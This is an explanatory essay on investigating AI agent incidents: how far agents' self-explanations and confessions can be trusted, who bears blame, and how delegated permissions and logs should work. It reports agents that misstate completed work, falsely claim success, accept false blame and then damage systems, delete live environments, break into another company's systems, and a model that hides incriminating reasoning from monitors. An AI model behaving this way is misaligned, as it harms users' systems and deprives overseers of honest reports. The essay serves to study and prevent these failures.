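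Comparisons within Young's test are more informative. Models acknowledged a hint about stolen answer keys in 79.4% of cases. The rate was only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. This matters especially for agents, because their sessions are full of their own earlier statements.

Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative still. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of Young's reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models suppress the information, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question might leave it out because nobody asked. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests more recent models with suggestions from users. Nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged a suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had influenced the answer. One model, trained to acknowledge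 influences in its reasoning, scored 0.74 for telling influential suggestions from harmless ones in its reasoning, but 0.50, the same as guessing, in its final answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes these tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look harder at option C and find a sound argument for it, which the reasoning would then report truthfully. This is a fair point about exam questions, but an investigator who suspects a planted instruction needs to know what prompted the argument, and such reasoning leaves that out.

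The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had a model decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explain its decision. Other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

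gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions go from 80% correct to 86%, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models tested. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, which suggests some self-knowledge.

However, 5–15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An average gain is useful to someone predicting thousands of decisions, but an auditor investigating one deleted database can't tell whether the agent's explanation is among the misleading ones.

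Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) states that the model's monitorability, roughly how well an overseer can detect misconduct from its reasoning, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Even so, an investigator who finds nothing incriminating in the reasoning should give that less weight than she might have with an older model.

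### Confessing to someone else's fault

An admission normally counts as strong evidence because few people admit to things they didn't do. Agents make false admissions more readily. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) started each run with work they had verified as correct, then falsely accused the agent of causing a later problem. The agent could find evidence that supported its work but not the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

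Claude Sonnet 5 accepted at least some of the blame in 3.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41.0% and the small model Qwen-3.5-9B in 68.7%. Another language model scored the runs, and its scores matched expert labels in 85% of those the researchers audited. Some agents then damaged the work. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a website's security certificate setting after acknowledging that no replacement existed, which took the secure site offline.

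How much an admission tells an investigator depends on how often the agent confesses falsely. Suppose an agent always admits real faults, and the investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it is at fault. If the agent falsely confesses 3.5% of the time when it isn't at fault, an admission raises that probability to about 97%. If it falsely confesses 41% of the time, an admission raises it to only 71%. Rates from a test built to provoke false confessions won't carry over exactly to an office, but the same apology can clearly deserve much more trust from one agent than from another. It also makes sense to ask "what happened to this file?" before "why did you delete it?".

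In the Replit and lecture-notes cases, other evidence confirmed the deletions, so nobody needed the confessions to establish them. The PocketOS agent's statement was likewise interesting mainly for the reason it gave, the part that outside evidence supports least.

### People make up explanations too

This may hold agents to a standard that people don't meet. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain such choices with everyday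 theories about what usually influences a choice, and that an outsider would give much the same explanation.

The parallel with a model that leaves out a planted hint is close. *Did the Model Use That?* draws a similar parallel with the work of psychologists who held that people infer the causes of their own behaviour much as an observer would.

It holds less well for the questions people ask after an incident at work. The shoppers didn't know why they preferred the right-hand pair, but they knew they were choosing stockings and trying to find the best. An employee who deletes 12 suppliers as duplicates usually has the same kind of knowledge, which Anscombe called practical knowledge. She may be wrong about what made her impatient and still be right that she was removing duplicates. Her explanation also commits her to some extent. If she says she removes suppliers without an order in five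 years, her colleagues can expect her to follow that rule next month and object if she doesn't. An agent in a new session may have no trace of the rule it cited in the last one.

In other respects, agents compare well with people. The people Nisbett and Wilson studied explained their own behavior little better than outsiders did, while the models Mayne and colleagues studied beat outside explainers, although the tasks are too different for a ranking. An engineer can also restore an agent's session to the moment before it acted, remove a suspected influence and run it again, which is impossible with a person.

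So the evidence about humans is a good reason to check employees' explanations too, as auditors and courts already do, but it is no reason to accept an agent's explanation unchecked.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) show how far a record of an agent's actions can correct its account of them, without any theory of what the agent intended. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, then compared the agents' final reports with their tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had seen no distinctive line from at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent misleadingly reported that the review was complete or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as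 often as agents that had opened every file.

Users find the same problem outside the laboratory. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misstating what it had done. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed it could see a reservation page without having taken the snapshot it needed to see one. Another agent sent an email that mentioned an attached handbook, but its tool call contained no attachment.

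The research organisation METR also relied on records when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. In August 2026 it published its inferences about the agents' motives, based on what they had done and written. Such records include what agents wrote at the time of the act, which an investigator can compare with the actions around it.

For the supplier folder, four kinds of record would help, provided that they come from the software and not from the agent's summary:

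- **The instruction.** "Clean up the supplier list" doesn't mention sharing anything, so an account that began "you asked me to share the folder" would fail immediately.
- **The material that the agent read.** If a supplier's record contained a request to open the folder, and the agent loaded that record before changing the settings, a planted instruction is a possible cause. If the agent loaded it only afterwards, that record can't be the cause.
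- **The tool calls.** If the agent opened the folder so that suppliers could check their details, its three emails ought to contain a link and ask them to do so. If the emails were about something else, the account loses most of its support.
- **The results.** The database might have returned a warning that outsiders could now read the documents. An agent that received the warning and carried on can't have been missing that information, whatever it wrote later.

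Checking results while the agent is still working may also help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that claim success when the system's state contradicts them. The rate of these false claims was 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44–52% in settings where the agent alone had control. The settings differed in other ways too, so verification may not explain the whole gap. The paper also warns against relying on a second language model to verify the work by reading the session, because such models tend to take confident wording as evidence that the work is complete.

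Even complete records can be consistent with more than one cause. The agent may have read the planted sentence but opened the folder for the suppliers' convenience. To test whether the sentence caused the action, an engineer could rerun the session in a sealed copy of the system, 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it. If the agent opened the folder in 18 runs with the sentence and one run without it, the sentence would be the likely cause, even if the agent said in all 19 runs that it acted for the suppliers' convenience.

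## Blame: who can fairly be held at fault

Suppose that a rival firm finds the supplier folder that the agent opened to outsiders, and reads the contracts in it. The head of purchasing asks who is responsible. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed how much that word can cover in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), with the story of a sea captain. The captain was responsible for the ship because of his post, and responsible for its loss because he got drunk and lost it. In the supplier case, the head of purchasing might be asking any of five questions:

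| Question | Term | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the leak? | Causation | The employee's instruction, the agent's request, the access an administrator granted, perhaps a sentence planted in a record |
| Who should give reasons? | Answerability | The employee for her instruction, the administrator for the access |
| Whose job was it? | Ownership of the task | The employee's, even while she sat in her meeting |
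| Who must make good the loss? | Liability | Probably the company, if a supplier claims damages |
| Who was at fault? | Blame | Still open after the other four answers |

Causing harm doesn't always mean being at fault for it, as when a burst pipe causes a flood. Liability doesn't establish blame either, since in many legal systems an employer must pay for the damage its driver does at work, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. Owning a task also doesn't establish blame. The issue tracker Linear assigns issues only to humans, which determines who owns an issue but not who is at fault for a mistake.

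Blame adds the judgement that somebody failed to act as they should have. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out that a hand hurts just as much when someone steps on it by accident as when they do it out of contempt, but people resent only the contempt. For the same reason, it can make sense to require a blameless company to pay for a loss, but it is unfair to blame an employee who did nothing wrong.

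### Control and knowledge

Aristotle excused people for what they do under compulsion or in ignorance, and most later accounts turn these two excuses into conditions for blame. The person must have had control, meaning that she could have acted differently and that this would have made a difference. She must also have known what she was doing and what might come of it, or been in a position where she should have known.

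Aristotle noted that ignorance doesn't excuse people who brought it on themselves, for example by getting drunk. The purchasing employee may not have known that the agent could change who sees a folder. If the set-up screen listed "manage sharing" and she clicked past it, she bears some of the fault. If the screen mentioned only "access to your files", more of the fault belongs to whoever designed it.

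Blame comes in degrees because control and knowledge do. She fully controlled the words she typed and partly controlled the agent's access. She had no control over what happened during the four minutes she was in a meeting, though she could have stayed to watch.

### The responsibility gap

With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets the two conditions for blame. The maker is at fault for defects, and the operator, who has read the manual, is at fault for misuse. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines are different because they change their own rules as they work, so in time neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control them well enough to deserve the blame.

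Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine could not fairly be blamed. Since he thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, he concluded that armies shouldn't use these weapons.

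Put together and applied to AI agents, the argument runs:

1. Someone deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over what led to it and could foresee it.
2. For some harmful acts of AI agents, no human had both.
3. An AI agent is not a fit target for blame.
4. So for some harmful acts of AI agents, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias's reason for premise 2 doesn't quite fit office agents, because a model's learned parameters normally don't change while it works. But a vague instruction and unfamiliar text can make an agent just as hard to predict.

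Negligence is a problem for premise 1. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message didn't foresee the collision, but people blame him because he should have. A defender can accept this and ask how specific the foresight has to be. If it is enough to know that agents sometimes do odd things, then everyone who uses one is at fault for whatever happens, and blame no longer separates careless users from careful ones. But almost nobody is ever at fault if a user has to foresee this agent opening this folder. In everyday judgement, people take a position between these two and ask whether the user could have foreseen the *kind* of harm. An administrator can foresee that an agent with power over sharing settings may one day share the wrong thing, without knowing which folder it will be. Premise 1 can still be defended by that standard, but it excuses far too few people for the argument to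 work.

Critics of premise 2 say that there are plenty of people to blame. Sven Nyholm (2018) argues that humans and machines mostly work as collaborators, with humans supervising. The humans set the goal, watch the results and can switch the machine off or change it, so he looks for those responsible among the supervisors. Maximilian Kiener (2025) goes further and describes an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

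Some cases resist this. Suppose the employee had good reason to think the agent could only edit records. The administrator had to grant it folder access, and the software offered reading and sharing only as a bundle. The vendor had tested the agent carefully and published a low error rate. Each of them acted reasonably on what they knew, and the folder still ended up open. Bovens's problem of many hands is usually about how hard it is to find out who did what, but here an investigator could find out everything and still have no one to blame much. Such cases are probably rarer than they look, because whether each person acted reasonably depends on what they could have asked the others. And if someone planted the instruction in the supplier's record on purpose, there is no gap in blame, since that person had control and foresight.

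Even if the gap exists, it may matter less in an office than in a war. People live with plenty of harm that is nobody's fault, and a company can compensate its suppliers and close the folder without finding a culprit. A gap is much harder to excuse when a company creates it, for example by splitting the work so that nobody who approves an agent's access learns what the agent does. Whoever split the work that way controlled the decision and could foresee the result.

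### Could an agent deserve blame itself?

Sparrow ruled out blaming the machine because he thought nobody can punish a thing that can't suffer. But people blame companies, which have no feelings of their own. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. List argued in 2021 that an AI system could in principle meet these conditions too.

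A present-day office agent appears to come fairly close to meeting the conditions for blame. Opening a folder of contracts matters morally, the agent can write a competent paragraph about confidentiality, and its request determines what happens. It is less clear that the understanding shown in the paragraph guides the request. The PocketOS agent could cite the rule it had broken. When a person does that, it makes the offence worse, because she understood the rule and ignored it. In an agent, it may only mean that the process that produced the statement had little to do with the one that produced the deletion.

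Blame also presupposes someone who can understand it and remember it, which an agent can't do if its next session starts with no memory of the last. A fit target should also be able to reject blame it doesn't deserve, and the agents that Mao and colleagues falsely accused often failed to.

These are facts about particular systems and could change. An agent that remembered a criticism for months, applied it to cases nobody had mentioned, and refused to accept false accusations would be a much better candidate for blame. Sparrow could still object that nothing bad happens to the agent when people blame it. List and Pettit's conditions don't require anything bad to happen to the agent, so the disagreement would be about what blame is for.

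Blaming an agent would not excuse the humans involved. Two burglars can both be fully to blame for the same burglary, and in principle an agent's blame need not reduce anyone else's, though people may not follow that principle in practice.

### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame falls on the human nearest to an automated system, even when that human had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's term refers to a person who absorbs the blame, which protects the system and whoever built it. If the gap argument were a prediction, we would instead expect incidents after which nobody gets the blame.

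One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing cooling water. They thought the valve was closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still went to the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying manually at that height, stalled the aircraft. The crash killed 228 people.

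In an office, an approval gate, where the software holds an action until a person allows it, can create a crumple zone. The supplier agent took 56 actions in four minutes. If the employee had approved each one at that pace, she would have had about four seconds per action. The log would then contain 56 approvals under her name, and a reader would naturally conclude that she had agreed to open the folder.

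The nearest human can still deserve some blame. The pilots of flight 447 made real mistakes, and some people who click "approve" have the time and information to do better. Elish's term applies when a person's blame exceeds their control, so anyone who uses it has to first examine how much control the person had. For the employee, that depends on what the approval window showed her, how long she had, and whether she could have refused without getting into trouble for slowing things down.

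### Two experiments on shifting responsibility

Two recent studies have findings that seem to conflict about whom people hold responsible when an AI takes part in the work. In one, some managers shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI, while in the other, people shifted it from the AI to the human.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said that their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. About a week later, the managers received five documents with errors planted in them and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The documents were the same for everyone except for the supposed author, which was an AI tool that the manager had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 who reported to the manager, or a human employee called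 Alex. The analysis covers 813 managers who finished the task and passed an attention check.

Across all of them, the label had no significant average effect on the main outcomes. The effects appeared among managers whose organisations already had agents on the chart. For them, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool went with these changes:

- **Review quality** fell by 7 points from 44%, or about 16%. The measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors that a manager caught (recall) with the share of her flags that were right (precision): F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A manager who makes ten flags, seven of them right, in a text with 20 errors has a precision of 70%, a recall of 35% and an F1 score of 47%.
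- **Requests for another reviewer** rose by 22 points from 50%, in a version of the question that penalised needless requests.
- **Perceived accountability** moved. The managers divided 100 points among themselves, their team, the AI and the leadership. Their own share fell by about 9 points from 51, and the AI's rose by about 8 from 19.

People assign responsibility to the AI, but nobody can discipline it or hold it legally liable, so enforceable responsibility stays with humans. Wiles and colleagues call this an accountability wedge. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose organisation named its agent Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

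The finding deserves some caution. If the 23% share held among those who finished, the subgroup had only about 60 managers per label. The difference in accountability between organisations with and without agents on the chart is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, while the results for review quality and extra reviews are stronger. The researchers didn't randomly assign which organisations had agents on their charts, so something else about these workplaces could explain the effect, although they tested firm size, industry and the manager's own AI use and found no similar pattern. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection among the planned outcomes but doesn't mention perceived accountability. The analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the team had planned the subgroup comparison. *Why You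 Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary from BCG, the consulting firm that co-ran the study, reports 18% fewer errors found but leaves out the subgroup.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. They ran four studies with 1,801 people from an online panel. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications, for instance by discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or another human. An audit had found the team at fault, but the story didn't show which member had made the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

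In every study, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the human's partner was an AI than when it was another person. In the first, 302 participants imagined themselves in the team and gave themselves 47.8 points with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one. In the second, 602 participants judged someone else, and the difference was 11 points for a filing error that made another team work overtime and about 13 for falsified financial records. (The paper's overview gives 14 for the falsified records, but its other statistics fit 13.) The difference was 9 to 10 points in two further studies.

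Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by perceived autonomy, arguing that people blame the human because they see the AI as less free to choose. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but didn't vary it, so the study can't establish that it caused the shift. The studies weren't preregistered, and all used imagined events at a bank.

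People also disagreed more than the averages show. With two humans, most answers were fairly close to an even split, but with an AI they varied much more. In the first study, people took more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human one, but they still gave themselves slightly less than half, so they held the AI responsible too.

### Do the designs explain the difference?

Partly. The most important difference is what each team compared:

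| | Wiles and colleagues | Nyilasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | AI employee against AI tool | AI partner against human partner |
| The human's role | Supervisor who reviews a draft | Equal member of a team |
| What has happened | No known harm | An audit has blamed the team |
| Who can receive responsibility | The manager, the team, the AI, leadership, others | The two team members |
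| Participants | Managers in HR and finance | Online panel |

Both studies' main results could be true if managers take less responsibility for an AI employee's work than for a tool's, but more than for a human's. Wiles and colleagues included a human employee, so their data allow a rough check. In organisations without agents on the chart, managers gave themselves about 4 points more responsibility for an AI employee's documents than for a human's. This matches the direction Nyilasy and colleagues found but isn't statistically significant. In organisations with agents on the chart, managers gave themselves about 6 points less. So the choice of comparison explains much of the conflict between the studies, but a real reversal remains in organisations with agents on the chart.

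Perceived autonomy might explain that too. People who see an agent listed as a colleague may think it is free to make its own decisions, and Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect they found could reverse when an AI has broad delegated authority. Nobody has tested this directly. A single experiment could test it by showing the same people the same error and varying who made it (a tool, an AI employee or a human) and how much authority the AI has in the story.

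Wiles advises in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that every agent should have a human owner who answers for it if it does something wrong. This would settle who is responsible, but an owner who can't limit what the agent does would be blamed for actions she couldn't control. A company that names an owner ought to give her the power to restrict the agent or switch it off.

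### Reviewing an incident without blame

Many software companies try to keep blame out of incident reviews. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in "Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture" (2012). Engineers whose actions contributed to an accident give a detailed account of what they did, saw and expected, without fear of punishment. Reviewers assume that each action made sense to the person at the time, and try to find out why. They change the system so that the next person is less likely to make the same mistake.

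The main reason for doing this is that the person who made the mistake usually knows the most about it, and someone who expects punishment has reason to leave things out. Aviation relies on the same idea. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

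When an agent causes a problem, the information the company needs is often embarrassing to give. The purchasing employee would have to admit that she spent three careless minutes on a one-line instruction, and the administrator would have to admit that he granted broad access because narrower access kept failing. In a blameless review, someone would ask the employee what the set-up screen showed about sharing, which is easier to answer honestly than "Why did you let it open the folder?"

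An agent needs no such protection, since it has no job to lose. Because blaming the agent upsets nobody, investigators may be tempted to stop at "Kevin made a mistake" without identifying who gave Kevin, the agent, its access.

Blameless review suits honest mistakes much better than recklessness, such as switching off a safeguard after two warnings, and most versions of a "just culture" reserve discipline for reckless acts. It also does little for outsiders, such as a supplier whose contracts leaked, who can reasonably want more than the company's list of improvements. In Bovens's terms, blameless review gives up consequences, at least for individuals, in exchange for a better explanation. A company can keep both by running one process to learn from the incident and another to decide on fault and compensation, with a rule about what information may pass between them.

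### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts and tribunals can't avoid the second kind of process. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

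Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

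The amount was tiny, but the reasoning bears on most of the distinctions above. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires fault, because in his view Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. He didn't need to identify a careless employee or decide what the chatbot intended, because he judged the company's conduct as a whole. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule through the link. Rivers didn't put Moffatt in the crumple zone by blaming him for this, because he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

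The decision doesn't establish that a company is liable for everything its AI does. The tribunal's decisions aren't binding precedent, and Air Canada offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked. Under the same legal test, a company that had tested its system thoroughly might show that it had taken reasonable care, and the customer would bear the loss. The chatbot also only gave information. If it had cancelled Moffatt's return flight, a tribunal would have had to consider what authority the airline had given the chatbot.

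### Kiro and the AWS outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses and also sells to customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Early in 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had played a part in an AWS outage the previous December. GeekWire sets out both sides of the dispute, but most of the evidence is inside Amazon, unlike in the Air Canada case, where everyone could read what the chatbot had written.

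Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that a 13-hour interruption began after engineers let Kiro make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the paper that engineers had let the AI resolve problems without human intervention, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal confirming a December interruption that affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said somebody had set up a role (a bundle of permissions) wrongly, which could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It also denied that there had been a second AWS outage. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in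 Amazon.

Both sides agree that there was an outage, and Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro was being used. They disagree mainly about what to call the cause, and calling it "user error, not AI" assumes that there can be only one. If both accounts are accurate, the outage needed both the faulty role and the agent's choice. The deletion would have failed if the role had been correct. Amazon points out that an engineer with the same faulty role *could* have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show that one would have. Most people asked to fix a problem in a live system don't start by deleting it. To settle this, we would need to know what the engineers asked for, what Kiro proposed, and how often people with the same role had done anything similar, but neither side has published that information.

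Fault is a separate question, and Amazon's position on it is stronger than its critics allow. A human set up the agent's role, and an agent should not accidentally be given the power to delete a live environment. But "user" doesn't identify who was at fault. It might mean the engineer who started Kiro, a colleague who configured the role months earlier, or the managers who let agents change live systems without a second person's review. If the outage really was foreseeable, as the senior employee said, then the managers had both knowledge and control. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a change only the company could have made. This doesn't prove earlier fault, though, and American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence because doing so would give people a reason to delay them.

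Both accounts call for some caution, because the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon sells the product whose reputation was at stake. Amazon was both the user and the vendor, so it made little practical difference whether the user or the vendor was at fault. If an outside customer had run Kiro with the same faulty role, "user error" would have been an argument for making the customer bear the loss.

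A similar argument followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference was then deleted. Amazon told Fortune for a separate article (2026) that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* attributes that one incident to an engineer who acted on inaccurate information.

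If the information came from an AI tool, the engineer's position is almost the reverse of the human's in the Kiro case. The engineer took the action personally and could have chosen not to, so they clearly had control. But they lacked knowledge, and whether that excuses them depends on how reliable the tool had been and how easily they could have checked its information.

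## Permissions: whose authority an agent uses

Amazon traced the Kiro outage to a misconfigured role. Anyone who connects an agent to workplace software has to decide how much the agent may do and in whose name it will act. People often make both decisions without noticing when they hand over a credential. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, Bucci and Lu distinguish authority, the legitimate right to act, from the technical ability to act. An agent has only the authority that a person or organisation has granted it, but if the software doesn't enforce those limits, the agent can do whatever its credential allows.

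In the supplier case, nobody decided that the agent should be able to share folders. It could do so because the employee could.

### Three ways to identify an agent

Suppose the agent opened the supplier folder at 14:03. The log line would depend on how the company had connected the agent:

| Design | Log line | Who appears to have acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Borrowed credential:** the agent signs in as the employee | 14:03, supplier folder, sharing changed to "anyone with the link", succeeded, user: purchasing employee | The employee, in person |
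| **Own account:** the agent signs in as itself | 14:03, supplier folder, sharing changed to "anyone with the link", succeeded, user: supplier agent | The agent, for nobody in particular |
| **Delegated token:** the agent's credential carries both names | 14:03, supplier folder, sharing changed to "anyone with the link", succeeded, subject: purchasing employee, actor: supplier agent | The agent, on the employee's behalf |

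Letting an agent use an employee's credentials is the easiest option to set up, and it stops the agent from doing anything she couldn't do herself. But the log then records the agent's actions as hers, so it can show her opening a folder while she was in a meeting. If the agent has her actual password, an administrator can't block it without blocking her too.

An agent with its own account is easy to identify and suspend. But if twenty people use the same agent, its name appears beside all their work, and an investigator needs another way to find out who asked for what. The account also has its own permissions, which may be broader than those of the person giving the instruction.

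The delegated token avoids most of these problems but takes more work, because every program the agent uses has to recognise the extra name and write it to the log. Even then, the log entry doesn't show why the agent opened the folder.

### How a token can carry two names

The usual basis for a delegated token is token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, set out how it works. In the supplier case the steps would be these:

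1. The agent program holds two tokens. The *subject token* represents the employee, on whose behalf the program is asking, and the *actor token* represents the agent.
2. The program sends both to the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens. It also specifies where it wants to use the new token (the supplier database) and for what (reading and merging records).
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's rules. It can refuse, or grant less than the program asked for.
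4. If the server agrees, it issues a new token with an expiry time. In the standard's worked example, the new token lasts one minute.
5. The agent program attaches the new token to its request. The database checks the token and can log both names.

Simplified, the new token would contain:

```
subject (sub):   purchasing employee
actor (act):     supplier agent
audience (aud):  supplier database
scope:           read records, merge records
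expires (exp):   14:04
```

Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the agent keeps an identity separate from the employee's. They contrast it with impersonation, where the receiving software can't tell the two apart. An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope or a short life, so a company may limit what its agent can do but have logs that attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

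Under the standard, the actor token is optional, and the server's operator decides whether to issue tokens that name both the employee and the agent. A company can therefore use token exchange and still end up with logs that show only the employee. The exchange also doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If an administrator cancels the employee's token at 14:02, a token that the agent obtained from it at 14:01 may keep working until it expires, which is a good reason to make such tokens short-lived.

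In "Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents" (2025), Tobin South and colleagues adapt this family of standards to AI agents. They propose three linked credentials: one that identifies the user, one that describes the agent and its capabilities, and a delegation token in which the user authorises that agent for a stated scope. A service could check all three before accepting a request. They also suggest letting users state limits in ordinary language, which software would turn into exact permissions. Somebody would then have to decide whether "clean up the supplier list" includes deleting entries. A language model would probably do the translating, so a person ought to check the result before it takes effect.

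Software makers don't yet agree on how to fill in the fields. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent an agent that acts for a person. The draft separates three identities that are easy to merge: the registered application, the person who authorised the action, and the actor using that authority. If a vendor registered one application and ran hundreds of agents through it, an investigator couldn't tell from the application's name which agent opened the folder.

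### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight doesn't also hand over the power to sign contracts. Delegated authority is normally smaller than the authority it comes from, and Bucci and Lu use the engineers' term for this, attenuation. If *E* is the set of things the employee may do, *A* the set for her agent, and *H* the set for a helper agent that her agent calls on, the rule is:

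H ⊆ A ⊆ E

This means that everything the helper may do, the agent may do, and everything the agent may do, the employee may do. For the supplier list, the sets could look like this:

- **Employee:** read, edit, merge and delete supplier records; share folders; send mail.
- **Clean-up agent:** read and merge supplier records.
- **Helper that looks for duplicates:** read supplier names and addresses.

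With these limits, the requests to open the folder and email the suppliers would have failed, whatever led the agent to make them. The 12 deletions would have failed too, so the agent would have had to give the employee a list of records to delete herself. The token in the PocketOS deletion lacked such limits, so it could delete a volume even though it was meant for web domains.

An agent can get broader permissions than anyone intended, even when each part of its request looks narrow. In token exchange, a token grants every requested operation at every requested service. Suppose an agent needs to read a shared folder and delete records in a database. If it requests both operations at both services in one token, it gets four rights, including the right to delete files from the folder. Using a separate token for each task would avoid this.

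Bucci and Lu give several reasons why authority tends to grow. Exact limits are tedious to define, programs request extra access as a precaution, and each hand-over can add a little more access. When the software can't grant anything narrower than full access, people may share credentials to get the work done.

A long chain of delegation can lose the record of who acted, as well as the limits on what they may do. Suppose the clean-up agent calls the helper, which calls an outside address-checking service. The actor field can contain a nested list of earlier actors, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no shared rules for preserving or checking that history. Their draft would add such rules. In its simpler versions, the authorisation server vouches for the chain, and in the stronger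 ones each actor also signs a proof of its own step. A program joins the chain only when it acts towards a later service, not when it merely receives a token.

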